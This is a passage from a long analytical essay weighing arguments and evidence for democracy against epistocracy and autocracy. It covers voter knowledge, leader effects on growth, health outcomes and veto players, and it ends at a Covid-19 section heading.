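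In *Democratic Reason* (2012), the political theorist Hélène Landemore defended democracy by arguing that including everybody is the safest policy, because we can't know in advance which perspectives we will need for a future problem, and larger groups tend to contain more perspectives. She calls this "numbers trump ability".

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson showed how little the theorem proves. Suppose each face of a die stands for a different problem-solver. Fifty rolls will almost certainly produce a group that includes all six. Rolling 10,000 times and keeping the best fifty results will almost certainly produce fifty copies of the single best solver. The first group beats the second because six different people can do more than one person repeated fifty times, which was already obvious. An employer choosing among real applicants can't hire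 fifty copies of the best one, so the theorem gives her no reason to ignore ability.

Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which ten solvers chosen at random from a pool of 6,840 beat the ten best individuals in the pool. Thompson reproduced the result, but groups she built to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure did worse than typical random groups. She attributed the result to randomness. The philosopher Daniel Singer disputed this in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), so the simulation may still support a modest claim about diversity.

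The small example also supports a point Romaniega makes about ability. Only Solver 1 can turn C into D. Without her, the group gets stuck at C however diverse its other members are, so it still needs someone who is good at the step the others can't do.

For politics, the most damaging assumption is that everyone agrees how good each solution is. Anna, Björn and Cecilia wanted different things from a congestion charge, so they would not have agreed on what would improve it. Even if diversity is as useful as Landemore thinks, a government of experts could recruit diverse experts. The idea that a group benefits from different kinds of knowledge is sensible, but people believed it before the theorem, and it holds more for some tasks than others. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* (2012) summarises earlier research as finding that diversity matters more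 when groups estimate a quantity, while ability matters more when they solve hard technical problems.

### What voters know

Whether real voters are more like the 51 percent voters or the 49 percent ones is a factual question. Many of them know very little. In 2016 the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that only 26 percent of Americans could name the three branches of their government. In 2024 it found that 65 percent could, so one year's figure may mislead, but about a third still couldn't.

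This ignorance is reasonable. One vote almost never decides a national election, so a person who spends her evenings studying tax policy gives up that time with almost no chance of changing the result. She would take more care over buying a car, because her choice determines which car she drives.

Voters' ignorance shifts election results by small amounts, but enough to decide a close election. If ignorance only made people vote at random, their votes would roughly cancel and do little harm, but they don't quite cancel. In *Uninformed Votes* (1996), the political scientist Larry Bartels used surveys from six American presidential elections to estimate how people would have voted if they had known as much as the best-informed voters like them. He estimated that incumbent presidents did almost five points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate, and Democrats almost two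 points better.

People can also vote sensibly on very little information if they know whom to trust. In November 1988 Californians faced five competing proposals on car insurance, some extremely complicated. Arthur Lupia surveyed voters as they left the polls and reported in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994) that those who knew hardly anything about the proposals, but knew which ones the insurance industry supported, voted much like people who had studied them. Voters can lose this shortcut, though, if an industry is able to hide its role.

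The economist Bryan Caplan goes further in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), arguing that voters are wrong about economics in the same direction, so their errors add up. His main evidence is a 1996 survey that put the same questions to 1,510 members of the public and 250 economists. Compared with the economists, the public trusted markets less and was more suspicious of foreigners, more worried about losing jobs to new technology, and gloomier about the economy in general. The public also thought foreign aid was a serious drag on the economy, although it was about 1 percent of the federal budget.

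Caplan tested whether economists disagree with the public out of self-interest, since they are richer than most people and have safer jobs. He estimated what members of the public would believe if they had an economist's education but kept their own income, job security and politics. Their estimated views moved most of the way toward the economists'. He explains the public's remaining errors by arguing that someone with a comforting but false belief about trade loses nothing by voting on it, because her vote won't change the policy.

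Caplan's method treats the economists' answers as the correct ones. That seems fair on foreign aid but riskier on trade. In *The China Shock* (2016), the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that competition from Chinese imports had depressed wages and employment in the most exposed American towns for at least a decade, much longer than most economists had expected. America as a whole may still have gained, but workers who feared for their towns in 1996 had noticed a danger the experts underrated, as we would expect from John Dewey's remark about the pinching shoe.

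### Judging by results

The more modest case for democracy requires only that voters reward governments that do well and punish those that do badly, even if they don't understand economic theory. Political scientists call this retrospective voting, and there is evidence that people are not very good at it.

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared county-level American election results from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparation saved about fifteen dollars in later damage. Relief payments are easier for voters to notice than damage that was prevented, so a president who wants votes has a good reason to underspend on preparation.

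Christopher Achen and Bartels think voters also punish governments for things no government could control. Their most famous example, which they retell in *Democracy for Realists* (2016), is a series of shark attacks that killed four people in New Jersey in July 1916. Tourists fled and the resorts lost their summer income. That November, President Woodrow Wilson's vote share in the beach counties was about three points lower than the rest of the state would lead us to expect. Achen and Bartels argue that voters punished the government because they were suffering, as they do after droughts and floods.

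Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall checked this in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* (2018). They collected records of every fatal shark attack in the United States and county results for every presidential election from 1872 to 2012, and found little sign that presidents lost votes because of shark attacks. The New Jersey effect also shrank when they analysed the data in other reasonable ways. They found that some of the fall in the beach towns came from ignoring changes in town boundaries. Achen and Bartels defended their analysis, but the larger dataset deserves more weight, because one state in one year is weak evidence for a general law about voters.

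The claim about bad weather has held up better. In *Make It Rain?* (2011), John Gasper and Andrew Reeves found that American voters did punish presidents and governors for severe weather damage, but responded much more strongly to what officials did about it. If a governor asked for federal help and the president refused, voters punished the president and rewarded the governor. Voters seem fairly discerning here, at least when they can see what was done and who did it.

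Voters also give too much weight to the recent economy. Achen and Bartels find that income growth in the months before an election affects the result far more than growth in the rest of the term, so a president can win re-election after three poor years if the fourth is good. In *Substituting the End for the Whole* (2014), Healy and Gabriel Lenz found that people meant to judge the whole term but relied on the final year because that information was easier to get. When the researchers gave them a simple figure for the whole term, they used it. So at least part of this error comes from how the news presents the economy, which is easier to change than how voters think.

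Group loyalty is harder to correct. In Achen and Bartels's account, most people choose a party because people like themselves support it, not because they have compared its policies with their own. They then adopt its opinions and sometimes its version of the facts. American inflation fell from about 13 percent in 1980 to about 4 percent in 1988 under Ronald Reagan, a Republican, yet in a 1988 survey more than half of strong Democrats said it had got worse. Some such answers express party loyalty rather than sincere belief. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), John Bullock and colleagues found that offering people small payments for correct answers sharply reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans, but voters have no such incentive in an election.

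Voters are better at judging sudden, visible events when it's obvious who caused them. They are bad at judging prevention and anything their party has told them how to interpret. We can't turn these findings into a single figure for how often voters judge results correctly.

### Brennan's alternative

In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan compares voters to a jury. If a jury convicted a man without listening to the evidence, or because it disliked his face, we would say it had wronged him even if he was guilty. Brennan thinks voters are in the same position towards everyone who has to live under the government they choose. He argues that people have a right to competent decisions when the stakes are high, so we should be willing to try epistocracy, which gives more power to the knowledgeable, if it would produce better decisions.

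He discusses several forms, including one in which citizens must pass an exam before they can vote and another in which everyone has one vote and can earn more by passing exams. John Stuart Mill proposed something like the second in 1861. As Schwartzberg recounts, Mill wanted workers to guard their own interests, but he would have given extra votes to graduates and members of the educated professions, and no vote to people who couldn't read or who lived on poor relief.

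The most serious objection to a voter exam is that whoever writes it could use it to choose who votes. Samuel Bagg points out in *The Power of the Multitude* (2018) that politicians already draw constituency boundaries to help themselves, and that an exam would be a much stronger tool. Brennan himself guesses that American Democrats would want either a very low or a very high educational requirement, while Republicans would want something in the middle, such as a high school diploma. A party with a small, temporary majority could set the requirement that suited it and make its majority last. It could then change the requirement again, with the support of an electorate it had already picked. Southern American states once used literacy tests, which officials made almost impossible to pass and in practice applied only to Black citizens.

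Brennan could propose that an independent commission run the exam. Commissions in Britain, Canada and Australia draw constituency boundaries without much scandal, so this is a better answer than Bagg allows. But someone who fails an unfair exam loses the vote she could have used to get it changed, while a voter whom a boundary commission treats unfairly keeps hers, and her party still has a reason to complain on her behalf.

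Even an honest exam would also change whose interests count. Suppose 60 percent of the richer half of a country pass and 30 percent of the poorer half do. The poorer half would then make up a third of the electorate instead of half. American governments already pay little attention to the poor when nobody else shares their views, and politicians would have even less reason to listen to them.

Brennan replies that badly informed people can't vote in their own interests, so losing the vote wouldn't harm them and they might gain from a better government. This doesn't fit well with his admission that taking the vote away from all Black Americans would make it easier for others to exploit them. If their votes protect them now, then people who would fail a test in social science can still vote in ways that serve their interests. Bagg suggests that members of disadvantaged groups often follow leaders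 who do understand the issues, much as the Californians in Lupia's study relied on their opinion of the insurers.

Another of Brennan's schemes is harder to fault on this ground. Everyone would vote, take a short quiz and report their income, race, sex and other demographic details. Statisticians would then estimate how the whole country would have voted if everybody had scored full marks, and that estimate would decide the election. Poor people would still count in proportion to their share of the population. But the few who did well on the quiz would have to represent all the others, from whom they might differ in ways the statisticians hadn't measured. A technical choice in the model could also decide a close election. Ordinary citizens can watch officials count paper ballots, which helps a losing party accept defeat, but few losers would accept a defeat that depended on a statistical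 model.

Brennan also has to show that knowing more makes people vote better, and Bagg thinks he hasn't. Voters choose between candidates, and someone who knows a great deal about politics can use that knowledge mainly to defend the side she was always going to support.

### How well do experts forecast?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested whether experts can predict political events. Starting in the 1980s, he asked 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living to estimate the probability of different outcomes, such as a country's growth speeding up, slowing down or staying the same. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that their forecasts were on average hardly more accurate than assigning every outcome the same probability, and less accurate than simple formulas that extended recent trends. Specialists were barely more accurate about their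 own subject than well-read people from other fields.

However, both groups did much better than a sample of undergraduates. This partly supports Brennan, because it suggests that a basic education in public affairs improves judgement. It gives less support to rule by specialists, since extra knowledge seems to stop helping quickly.

Experts' accuracy depended more on how they thought than on their credentials. Those who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many ideas and often changed their minds. Visionary system-builders usually think in the first way. They also speak confidently, which may help them win power in any political system.

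Tetlock later found people who forecast much better. In a tournament that an American intelligence research agency began in 2011, he and his colleagues recruited thousands of volunteers and scored their forecasts. The best 2 percent, whom he called superforecasters, continued to do well year after year. Many had no professional connection with the subjects they predicted. They answered precise questions, most of which had an answer within about a year, and they found out how they had done. Few political decisions offer these conditions. Identifying skilled forecasters requires looking at their records, which an exam in civics or economics doesn't measure.

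A good forecaster can tell a government what a tax will probably do, but has no special authority on whether the country should want it. Governments can use her forecasts without giving her power. Mill wanted trained experts to draft laws while elected representatives criticised and controlled them, and modern democracies do something similar when they delegate interest rates to a central bank that the legislature can reform. The danger in epistocracy is that people whom the experts fail could no longer object effectively, and Dewey expected experts who did not face such objections to become less wise.

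### Keeping anyone from capturing the state

Bagg largely accepts the critics' view of voters. He thinks the jury theorem and the diversity theorem fail to refute it, and that democrats should stop looking for wisdom in the electorate. He thinks elections are valuable because they make it harder for any one group to capture the state, meaning to use its power for that group's own ends at everyone else's expense.

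Bagg's argument is about what rulers can do to stay in power. In *The China Model* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Bell defends a political meritocracy in which officials rise by examination and performance, without competitive national elections. Bell would add a freer press and independent checks to prevent abuses. But merit in politics is a vague standard, and the people already at the top would apply it. They could promote their allies at every level and gradually take over the bodies meant to check them. Bell relies on moral education to stop them. Bagg notes that Xi Jinping appears to have used an anti-corruption campaign this way before China abolished presidential term limits in 2018.

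Elected leaders also want to entrench themselves, but it is harder for them. They can't be sure of winning the next election, so they have to consider what their opponents would do with any new powers they create. The opposition is already organised and has strong reason to resist. Some judges, journalists and officials will also defend the rules on principle, and they are more likely to hold out if a new government may soon reward them for it.

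This requires very little of voters. If they chose between the two parties by tossing coins, and each party won about half the time, the government would have no electoral reason to govern well, as Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn objected to William Riker. But the government would still have a good reason not to build a secret police, because its rivals would have an even chance of inheriting it.

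Votes give groups leverage over politicians that choosing rulers by lottery would not, although Bagg does favour randomly selected citizens as overseers. A politician who might lose by a few thousand votes has to be careful about offending any group that could supply them. Even voters who know little about policy and vote out of loyalty give their group some leverage, as long as that loyalty has some connection with their interests. Requiring voters to pass an exam would take this leverage away from the groups that already have the least of it.

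Bagg argues against capture, but he doesn't want a weak state. In the early twentieth century, the US Supreme Court repeatedly struck down labour laws that large majorities supported, and he thinks this mainly protected industrialists. If a government can't restrain great private wealth, the people who own that wealth may eventually control it. He admits that this has already happened to a considerable extent in many democracies. He claims only that the alternatives make capture easier and that their promised benefits are too doubtful to justify the risk.

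### Which mistakes it can survive

Bagg's defence of democracy depends on nobody being sure of staying in power, so it can tolerate most of the voter errors that embarrass defenders of democracy. It doesn't matter much if voters can't name the branches of government, or blame a president for a drought, or prefer a mediocre trade policy. Even a good government that loses office through bad luck will probably get another chance.

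Democracy can't work as a check if voters forgive their own side for attacking the rules. Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik tested this in *Democracy in America?* (2020) by asking Americans to choose between imaginary candidates, some of whom supported measures such as ignoring the rulings of judges from the other party. Only a small fraction of voters would abandon their own party's candidate over this. Group loyalty therefore weakens the check more than ignorance does. Venezuelans elected Hugo Chávez in 1998 and kept re-electing him while he packed the supreme court and forced a hostile television channel off the air. By 2024 voters could no longer remove the government, and Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro, stayed in office even though tally sheets collected by the opposition showed its candidate beating him by about two to one.

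Voters' mistakes are also dangerous when a government can cause them, because such mistakes make an incumbent safer, while random ones keep him uncertain of winning. If people vote on their income in the year before an election, a president can arrange a boom for that year. If they all rely on the same television news, he can try to control it.

A government can do harm without being captured. If voters won't reward it for maintaining the levees, it may let them decay without breaking any rule or favouring any faction. Voters can vote it out after a flood, but the next government will face the same voters and have the same reason to neglect the levees.

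## Do democracies get better results than autocracies?

Voters judge badly in some predictable ways, but rulers whom nobody can remove make mistakes too. The instrumental argument therefore depends on which kind of government gets better results. Simple averages strongly favor democracies. Between 1960 and 2010, income per person averaged about $8,100 a year in democracies and $2,100 in other countries. In democracies 33 children died for every thousand births, compared with 77 elsewhere. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) reports these averages, but much of the paper explains why such comparisons mislead.

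Rich countries are more often democratic, but something else in their history may have caused both their wealth and their democracy. Economists can avoid this problem by comparing each country with its own past. But dictatorships tend to fall during recessions, which distorts the comparison. Suppose a country's income drops from 100 to 92, the dictator flees, and income climbs back to 100 in three years. If we count from the year he fled, democracy seems to have produced growth of almost 9 percent, though most of it would have come anyway when the recession ended. If we instead compare average income before and after he fled, democracy seems to have made the country poorer, because the later average includes the low incomes left by the recession.

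### How much richer does democracy make a country?

Acemoglu and colleagues dealt with both problems by estimating an equation for 175 countries:

income = β × democracy + γ₁ × last year's income + … + γ₄ × income four years ago + country effect + year effect + error

Income here is the logarithm of GDP per person, and democracy is either 1 or 0. The country effect captures whatever stays the same about a country, such as its geography, and the year effect captures events that affect the whole world. Including past incomes adjusts for the recession, so the equation in effect compares a new democracy with countries that went through a similar slump but remained dictatorships.

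The benefit builds up slowly. In a simpler version of the model with only one past year of GDP, a new democracy gains about 0.97 percent in its first year and keeps 97.3 percent of each gain from one year to the next. The gains add up to 0.97/(1 − 0.973), or about 36 percent. The researchers prefer the version with four past years, which gives a long-run gain of 21 percent, with a wide margin of error from about 7 to 35 percent. In that version, GDP per person is about 17 percent higher after 25 years. They describe the effect as about 20 percent higher GDP per person, which is equivalent to growing roughly 0.7 percentage points faster every year for 25 years.

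This method could still go wrong if something else changed when the dictator fell. To check, Acemoglu and colleagues used the fact that countries often become democratic in regional waves, as in Latin America in the 1980s. They predicted each country's political system from what was happening to similar regimes nearby, so that the country's own circumstances couldn't drive the result, and found an effect of about 25 percent. But a wave can bring other changes too. In eastern Europe after 1989, elections and market reforms arrived together, so it is hard to say how much of the later growth came from the elections.

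The researchers found no sign that poor countries need a dictatorship before democracy can help them. Democracy helped poor countries about as much as rich ones, though it helped more where more people had attended secondary school.

A comment with the same title, Eberhardt's *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), showed that these results are sensitive to small changes in the sample. Eberhardt removed the countries with the shortest records and, separately, the most recent years. Several estimates stopped being statistically significant once he had removed between 3 and 8 percent of the data. In one case, removing 5 percent cut the estimated effect from 25 percent to 8 percent.

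The original method treats democracy as having the same effect everywhere and a global shock, such as a financial crisis, as hitting every country alike. He suspected that these assumptions were too strong. When he dropped both, the average effect fell to about 10 percent, half the original figure, but this estimate hardly changed when he removed data.

### Has democracy become bad for growth?

Narita (2021), in *Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century*, concluded that democracy has slowed economic growth this century. In the April 2025 version, his median estimate is that being one standard deviation more democratic, roughly the difference between Mexico and Denmark, lowered a country's growth by 2.2 percentage points a year from 2001 to 2019. He found no significant harm in the 1980s and 1990s. He thinks growth suffered because populism and protectionism rose in democracies and held back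 trade and investment. This is consistent with Bryan Caplan's argument that voters underrate markets and distrust foreigners.

In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), Luis Martínez compared official figures with satellite pictures of lights at night and estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 percent. This overstatement doesn't explain Narita's result, because he still found that democracies grew more slowly when he repeated his analysis with night lights in place of GDP.

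His method is the weak point. He compares countries, and to isolate the effect of democracy, he uses five kinds of historical facts that help predict how democratic a country is today. One is how many European settlers and soldiers died of disease there in colonial times. Europeans settled where they could survive, and they brought institutions that limited the power of governments. If settler deaths affect recent growth only through democracy, he can use them to estimate democracy's effect.

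That is a lot to assume, because Acemoglu and two other economists used settler deaths in 2001 to explain why some former colonies are rich. Since about 2000, poor countries have tended to grow faster than rich ones, which they hadn't done in earlier decades. So former colonies with few settler deaths, which tend to be richer, would probably have grown more slowly after 2000 even if democracy had no effect. Some of Narita's evidence on causes has a similar problem. He finds that school enrolment grew more slowly in democracies, but it can't grow much where nearly every child already goes to school.

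Narita anticipated this objection. The negative effect remained when he adjusted for each country's starting income, left out China and the United States, or gave every country equal weight. He also tried methods that allow for some of the historical facts being unsuitable. All seven of the resulting estimates of the effect on growth from 2001 to 2019 were negative, but only two were clearly different from zero.

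His main estimate is also suspiciously large. He puts the political difference between China and the United States at three standard deviations, which implies a growth difference of 6.6 percentage points a year. China grew by about 9 percent a year in that period and the United States by about 2, so politics would explain nearly the whole gap, and the advantages of starting poor and copying other countries' technology would explain almost none of it.

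The studies also disagree because they address different questions. Acemoglu and colleagues studied what happens when a country becomes democratic, so Denmark, which was a democracy throughout, adds almost nothing to their estimate of the effect. Narita studied whether countries that were already more democratic in 2000 grew faster afterwards. When he applied the other team's method to data from this century, the results were inconclusive, although they weakly suggested that becoming democratic helps less than it used to.

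The before-and-after comparisons are better evidence, because a country resembles its own past more than it resembles other countries. They suggest that becoming a democracy in the late twentieth century made a country perhaps 10 to 20 percent richer in the long run. For this century, nobody has shown convincingly whether the effect is positive or negative.

### What happens when a ruler dies

Average results are little help in judging whether autocracy is a risky gamble, as the economist Dani Rodrik called it. If it is, results should depend more on the ruler in an autocracy than in a democracy.

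A ruler's effect on the economy is hard to measure because rulers often lose office when the economy is bad. Jones and Olken (2005) avoided this problem in *Do Leaders Matter?* by studying rulers who died in office from illness or accidents, since such deaths don't depend on the state of the economy. They excluded assassinations, which a failing economy might provoke. This left 57 deaths between 1945 and 2000 with enough data to use.

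For each ruler's death, Jones and Olken compared growth in the five years before with growth in the five years after. Growth changed more around these deaths than at other times in the same country, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse, which suggests that rulers affect growth. From the size of these changes, they estimated that a ruler who is one standard deviation better than average, which means better than about five out of six, adds at least 1.5 percentage points to annual growth.

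Jones and Olken estimated that a good ruler in an autocracy raises annual growth by 2.1 percentage points compared with an average ruler. After ten years, the country would be about 23 percent richer than under the average ruler. An equally bad ruler would leave it about 19 percent poorer. In democracies, they couldn't detect any effect of leaders on growth.

Elected leaders may still influence growth, because the test only detects differences between a leader and the successor, and when a prime minister dies, a colleague with similar views usually takes over. The leaders who died in office were also about eight years older than other leaders. Still, autocrats had especially large effects where there were no political parties and no detectable effect where parties existed, which suggests that limits on power matter.

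### How good were the good autocrats?

In 2009 the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman wrote that one-party rule by "a reasonably enlightened group of people", as in China, could have great advantages, because such a government can simply impose difficult but necessary policies. Rulers credited with governing this way are often called benevolent autocrats, and their admirers usually cite how fast their countries' economies grew.

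That evidence is much weaker than it seems. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated how much individual leaders had contributed to growth since 1950, using a method that education researchers use to judge teachers by their pupils' test scores. They subtracted what was happening in the region at the time, and part of the growth that the country had under its other leaders. Then they reduced whatever was left, because much of it was likely to be luck. If we ignore differences between countries, the share of an unusual growth record that we should credit to the leader is

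*L*² / (*L*² + *N*²/*T*)

where *L* is how much leaders vary in quality, *N* is how much growth jumps around from year to year for other reasons, and *T* is the number of years in office. In autocracies, they put *L* at 1.35 percentage points and *N* at 5.0. Suppose an autocrat rules for six years and growth is 3 points above normal. The formula gives a share of 0.30, so our best guess is that he added 0.9 points a year and luck added the rest. In an established democracy, where growth is steadier, the same record would earn the leader about 1.5 points.

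Of roughly 650 leaders, only about 7 percent had an effect on growth that Easterly and Pennings could distinguish from zero. In their simulations, judging leaders by average growth was less accurate than assuming they were all equally good. So even if some autocrats are excellent for growth, we usually can't tell which ones, even in hindsight.

Lee Kuan Yew passes this test. Singapore's income per person grew by 6.3 percent a year during his thirty years in the data, and Easterly and Pennings credit him with 2.1 percentage points of that. Deng Xiaoping doesn't pass, because China's growth was erratic and was also high under most of its other leaders. Easterly and Pennings admit that this is partly unfair to Deng, since a leader who changes his country permanently gets too little credit when his successors also do well.

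Seretse Khama, the first president of Botswana, has the highest score on the list, about 3.3 points a year. Easterly and Pennings treat his record as support for the idea of the benevolent autocrat, because Botswana's democracy score is below their cut-off for an established democracy. But Khama governed under regular competitive elections, and voters finally removed his party from power in 2024. If democracy means that voters choose their leaders and can remove them, Khama was a democratic leader.

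Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, tested whether good autocrats are more common than chance would produce. Using data on 133 countries from 1858 to 2010, they looked for autocrats under whom growth was significantly above or below the average for all countries and years. By chance alone, about 2.5 percent of the 661 autocrats (16 or 17) should land in each group. In the main analysis, 3.3 percent (about 22) were significantly good for growth, which is too close to 2.5 percent to mean much, while 6.8 percent (about 45) were significantly bad.

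This comparison could be unfair to autocrats who took over countries that were going to grow slowly under anyone. So Rizio and Skali also compared growth before and after these rulers took power. Growth was no faster under the supposedly good autocrats than before, which suggests that many were lucky in their timing. Under the bad ones, growth fell. The data are so noisy that a few autocrats could have done real good, as Lee probably did, without visibly changing the overall results. But those results are no reason to expect the next ruler who takes unlimited power to do as well as Lee.

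### Singapore and China

Singapore is a biased test of autocracy because it is chosen for its success. A fairer test would include everyone who held similar power in the 1960s, however their countries later fared. Mobutu seized power in Congo in 1965, and by the time he fell in 1997, income per person had more than halved, according to the figures that Rizio and Skali use. Guinea stagnated under Sékou Touré until he died in 1984. A citizen of a new country who was offered an unremovable ruler in 1965 would have faced this whole range of possible outcomes.

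China's record can support either side, depending on the starting date. Jones and Olken report that its economy grew by 1.7 percent a year under Mao, a rate that doubles income in about 41 years, and by 5.9 percent afterwards, which doubles it in about 12. Measured from 1978, when Deng took charge, China is one of the greatest economic successes in history, but a count from 1949 also includes the famine and the Cultural Revolution. The same party ruled throughout without competitive elections, and it changed direction only after Mao died.

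China's success after 1978 is a serious problem for the claim that democracies always do better, although it is only one case. The World Bank estimates that close to 800 million Chinese people escaped extreme poverty in four decades, and democratic India grew more slowly for most of that time.

The evidence that democracies have fewer disasters is stronger than the evidence that they do better on average. The political scientist Carl Henrik Knutsen argued in *A business case for democracy* (2021) that democracy's clearest economic benefit is steadier growth with fewer severe slumps. The surplus of bad autocrats that Rizio and Skali found fits this, as does the much greater volatility that Easterly and Pennings found in autocracies. Autocracies are poorer, though, and many depend on a single export such as oil, so their political systems can't be responsible for all of the volatility.

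### Do people live longer?

Health is a useful second test, because a country's economy can grow quickly while most of its people see little benefit. In *The relationships between democratic experience, adult health, and cause-specific mortality*, Thomas Bollyky and colleagues (2019) studied 170 countries between 1980 and 2016. They found that life expectancy at age 15, leaving out deaths from HIV, rose by an average of 3 percent in the ten years after a country became democratic. For a fifteen-year-old who could otherwise expect to live another 55 years, a 3 percent increase would add about a year and eight months.

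They also compared deaths from particular causes with a country's democratic experience, a measure of how much democracy it has had over time. The average country's increase in democratic experience over twenty years went with about 10 percent fewer deaths from heart disease and strokes, and about 9 percent fewer from tuberculosis. Their explanation is that foreign donors pay for much of the fight against HIV and childhood infections even in dictatorships, whereas fighting heart disease depends more on a country's own government.

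This result is surprising because heart disease, like the chronic hunger that India's elections did so little to prevent, kills slowly and rarely makes the news. Perhaps voters notice whether there is a working hospital nearby, even if they don't notice death rates. The study also can't rule out that something else that came with democracy improved people's health.

Masayuki Kudamatsu's *Has Democratization Reduced Infant Mortality in Sub-Saharan Africa?* (2012) uses surveys from 28 African countries to compare babies born to the same mother before and after her country became democratic. This keeps differences between families from distorting the result. Infant mortality fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about 12 percent of the average rate.

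Michael Ross was less encouraging in *Is Democracy Good for the Poor?* (2006). He pointed out that many international datasets left out autocracies with good health records because those governments didn't publish figures. Once he filled in the missing data, he found that democracy had little or no effect on infant and child deaths. Democracies did spend more on health and education, but he thought the money mostly helped people with middle and high incomes. That would fit the evidence that elected governments pay little attention to poor people's views when nobody else shares them. Kudamatsu's study isolates cause and effect better, but it covers only one region, so the benefit it found for children may not hold elsewhere.

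### Is it the power to remove rulers?

None of these studies shows that democracies do better because voters can remove their rulers. Acemoglu and colleagues say their measure covers a bundle of institutions that tend to improve together, including elections, limits on executive power and wider participation in politics. Jones and Olken can't isolate why autocrats matter more, either. An autocrat faces fewer constraints than a democratic leader, usually comes to power in a different way and is harder to remove, and the 57 deaths they study are too few to separate the effects of these differences.

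Some researchers have tried to separate the effects of democracy's different parts. Bollyky and colleagues found that their measure of democracy was no longer associated with fewer deaths from non-communicable diseases and injuries once they removed free and fair elections from it. Vanessa Boese-Schlosser and Markus Eberhardt compared the effects of different institutions in *How Does Democracy Cause Growth?* (2023), and concluded that the most important were free expression, clean elections and a legislature that can constrain the executive. Both results suggest that elections contribute to democracy's benefits, but clean elections could help by making governments responsive to voters as well as by letting voters remove them.

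The measure of democracy developed by José Antonio Cheibub and two colleagues comes closer to capturing reversibility. It counts a country as democratic only if, among other things, power has changed hands under the same electoral rules that brought the incumbent to office. Using this measure, Eberhardt usually finds no significant effect on income with the methods that Acemoglu and colleagues prefer, but an effect of 8 to 12 percent with his own. The answer therefore depends on the statistical method, which is a problem for the view that removal is what matters.

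The most direct evidence comes from elections that a government only just won or lost. In *Electoral Turnovers* (2022), Benjamin Marx, Vincent Pons and Vincent Rollet studied national elections around the world since 1945. Countries where the incumbent narrowly lost should be much like those where the incumbent narrowly won, so later differences are probably due to the change of government. They found that countries had stronger economies and less perceived corruption after a change. They think new leaders work harder because they still have a reputation to make. This supports the idea that removing a government can help, even if voters did it for poor reasons. But the study only compares elections with other elections, so it doesn't show how much of the gap between democracies and autocracies comes from voters removing governments.

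The threat of removal might also work without voters. Rizio and Skali describe a model by the economists Timothy Besley and Kudamatsu in which a dictator governs well because a small group of insiders can replace him and keep their own positions. Curtis Yarvin gave his board of directors a similar job, and this kind of check may help explain why autocrats made less difference to growth in countries with political parties. In the model, the check works only as long as the dictator fails to entrench himself. Mao's colleagues had the formal power to remove him after the famine, but they pushed him into the background for a few years instead. In 1966 he launched the Cultural Revolution and purged many of them.

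## Are democracies too slow?

Trial and error works only if corrections arrive in time. In the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, infections in many countries doubled about every three days, and at that rate a two-week delay multiplies them by about 25. Curtis Yarvin thinks elected governments have too many procedures to cope with rapid change. If he is right, voters could judge results well and still correct their government's mistakes too late.

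A government can be slow to notice a problem, decide what to do, or carry out its decision. A ruler nobody can remove has an obvious advantage only in deciding. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues about a dangerous new infection, and four days later the police reprimanded him for spreading rumours. The Chinese government didn't confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. Three days later, it closed off a city of 11 million people.

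Elected governments were slow to act on what they knew about Covid-19. Newspapers were reporting the outbreak in Wuhan by late January 2020, but Italy didn't order a national lockdown until 9 March, and Britain didn't order one until 23 March.

### Every veto works in both directions

The political scientist George Tsebelis explained why some governments take so long to decide. In *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), he defined a veto player as a person or group whose agreement a government needs to change the status quo. Some get their power from the constitution, such as a president or a second chamber, and others are parties in a governing coalition. Counting veto players lets researchers compare the United States, which has a president and two chambers, with Denmark, which has one chamber and many parties. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis argues that policy becomes harder to change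 when there are more veto players or when they disagree more.

Suppose a farm subsidy stands at 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. After an election, the president and the lower house both want to cut it to 20, but the upper house wants 65. The upper house will accept only an increase, which the other two refuse, so the subsidy stays at 60. If the upper house wanted 50, it would accept anything from 40 to 60, so the other two could cut the subsidy to 40.

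The voters in this example removed a government and kept its policy. Checks and balances can therefore reduce reversibility, although people usually defend them as protection against bad decisions. Whether the protection is worth the cost depends on where the harm comes from. Imagine that each veto player, deciding independently, approves 80 percent of good changes and 40 percent of bad ones:

| Veto players | Bad changes that pass | Good changes that pass | Attempts needed, on average, to pass a good change |
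|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 80% | 1.25 |
| 3 | 6.4% | 51% | 1.95 |
| 5 | 1.0% | 33% | 3.05 |

Veto players can block the repeal of bad laws. If a government tries to repeal a bad law once every two years, the law lasts about two and a half years with one veto player and about six with five. But five veto players let so few bad laws pass that people still spend much less time living under them. The extra vetoes are worth having as long as the danger comes from new laws.

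Extra veto players do more harm than good when the danger comes from something other than a new law. A new virus or technology can make existing law inadequate, and then each extra veto only adds delay. Extra veto players also do little good if one veto player profits from a bad law, because that player will block every attempt to repeal it.

Poland took vetoes to an extreme. From 1652 a single member of its parliament could end a session and cancel everything the session had passed. Reformers abolished this rule in 1791, in a special kind of session where it didn't apply. By then Poland's neighbours had already taken a large part of the country, and they took the rest within four years.

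### Covid-19, early and late

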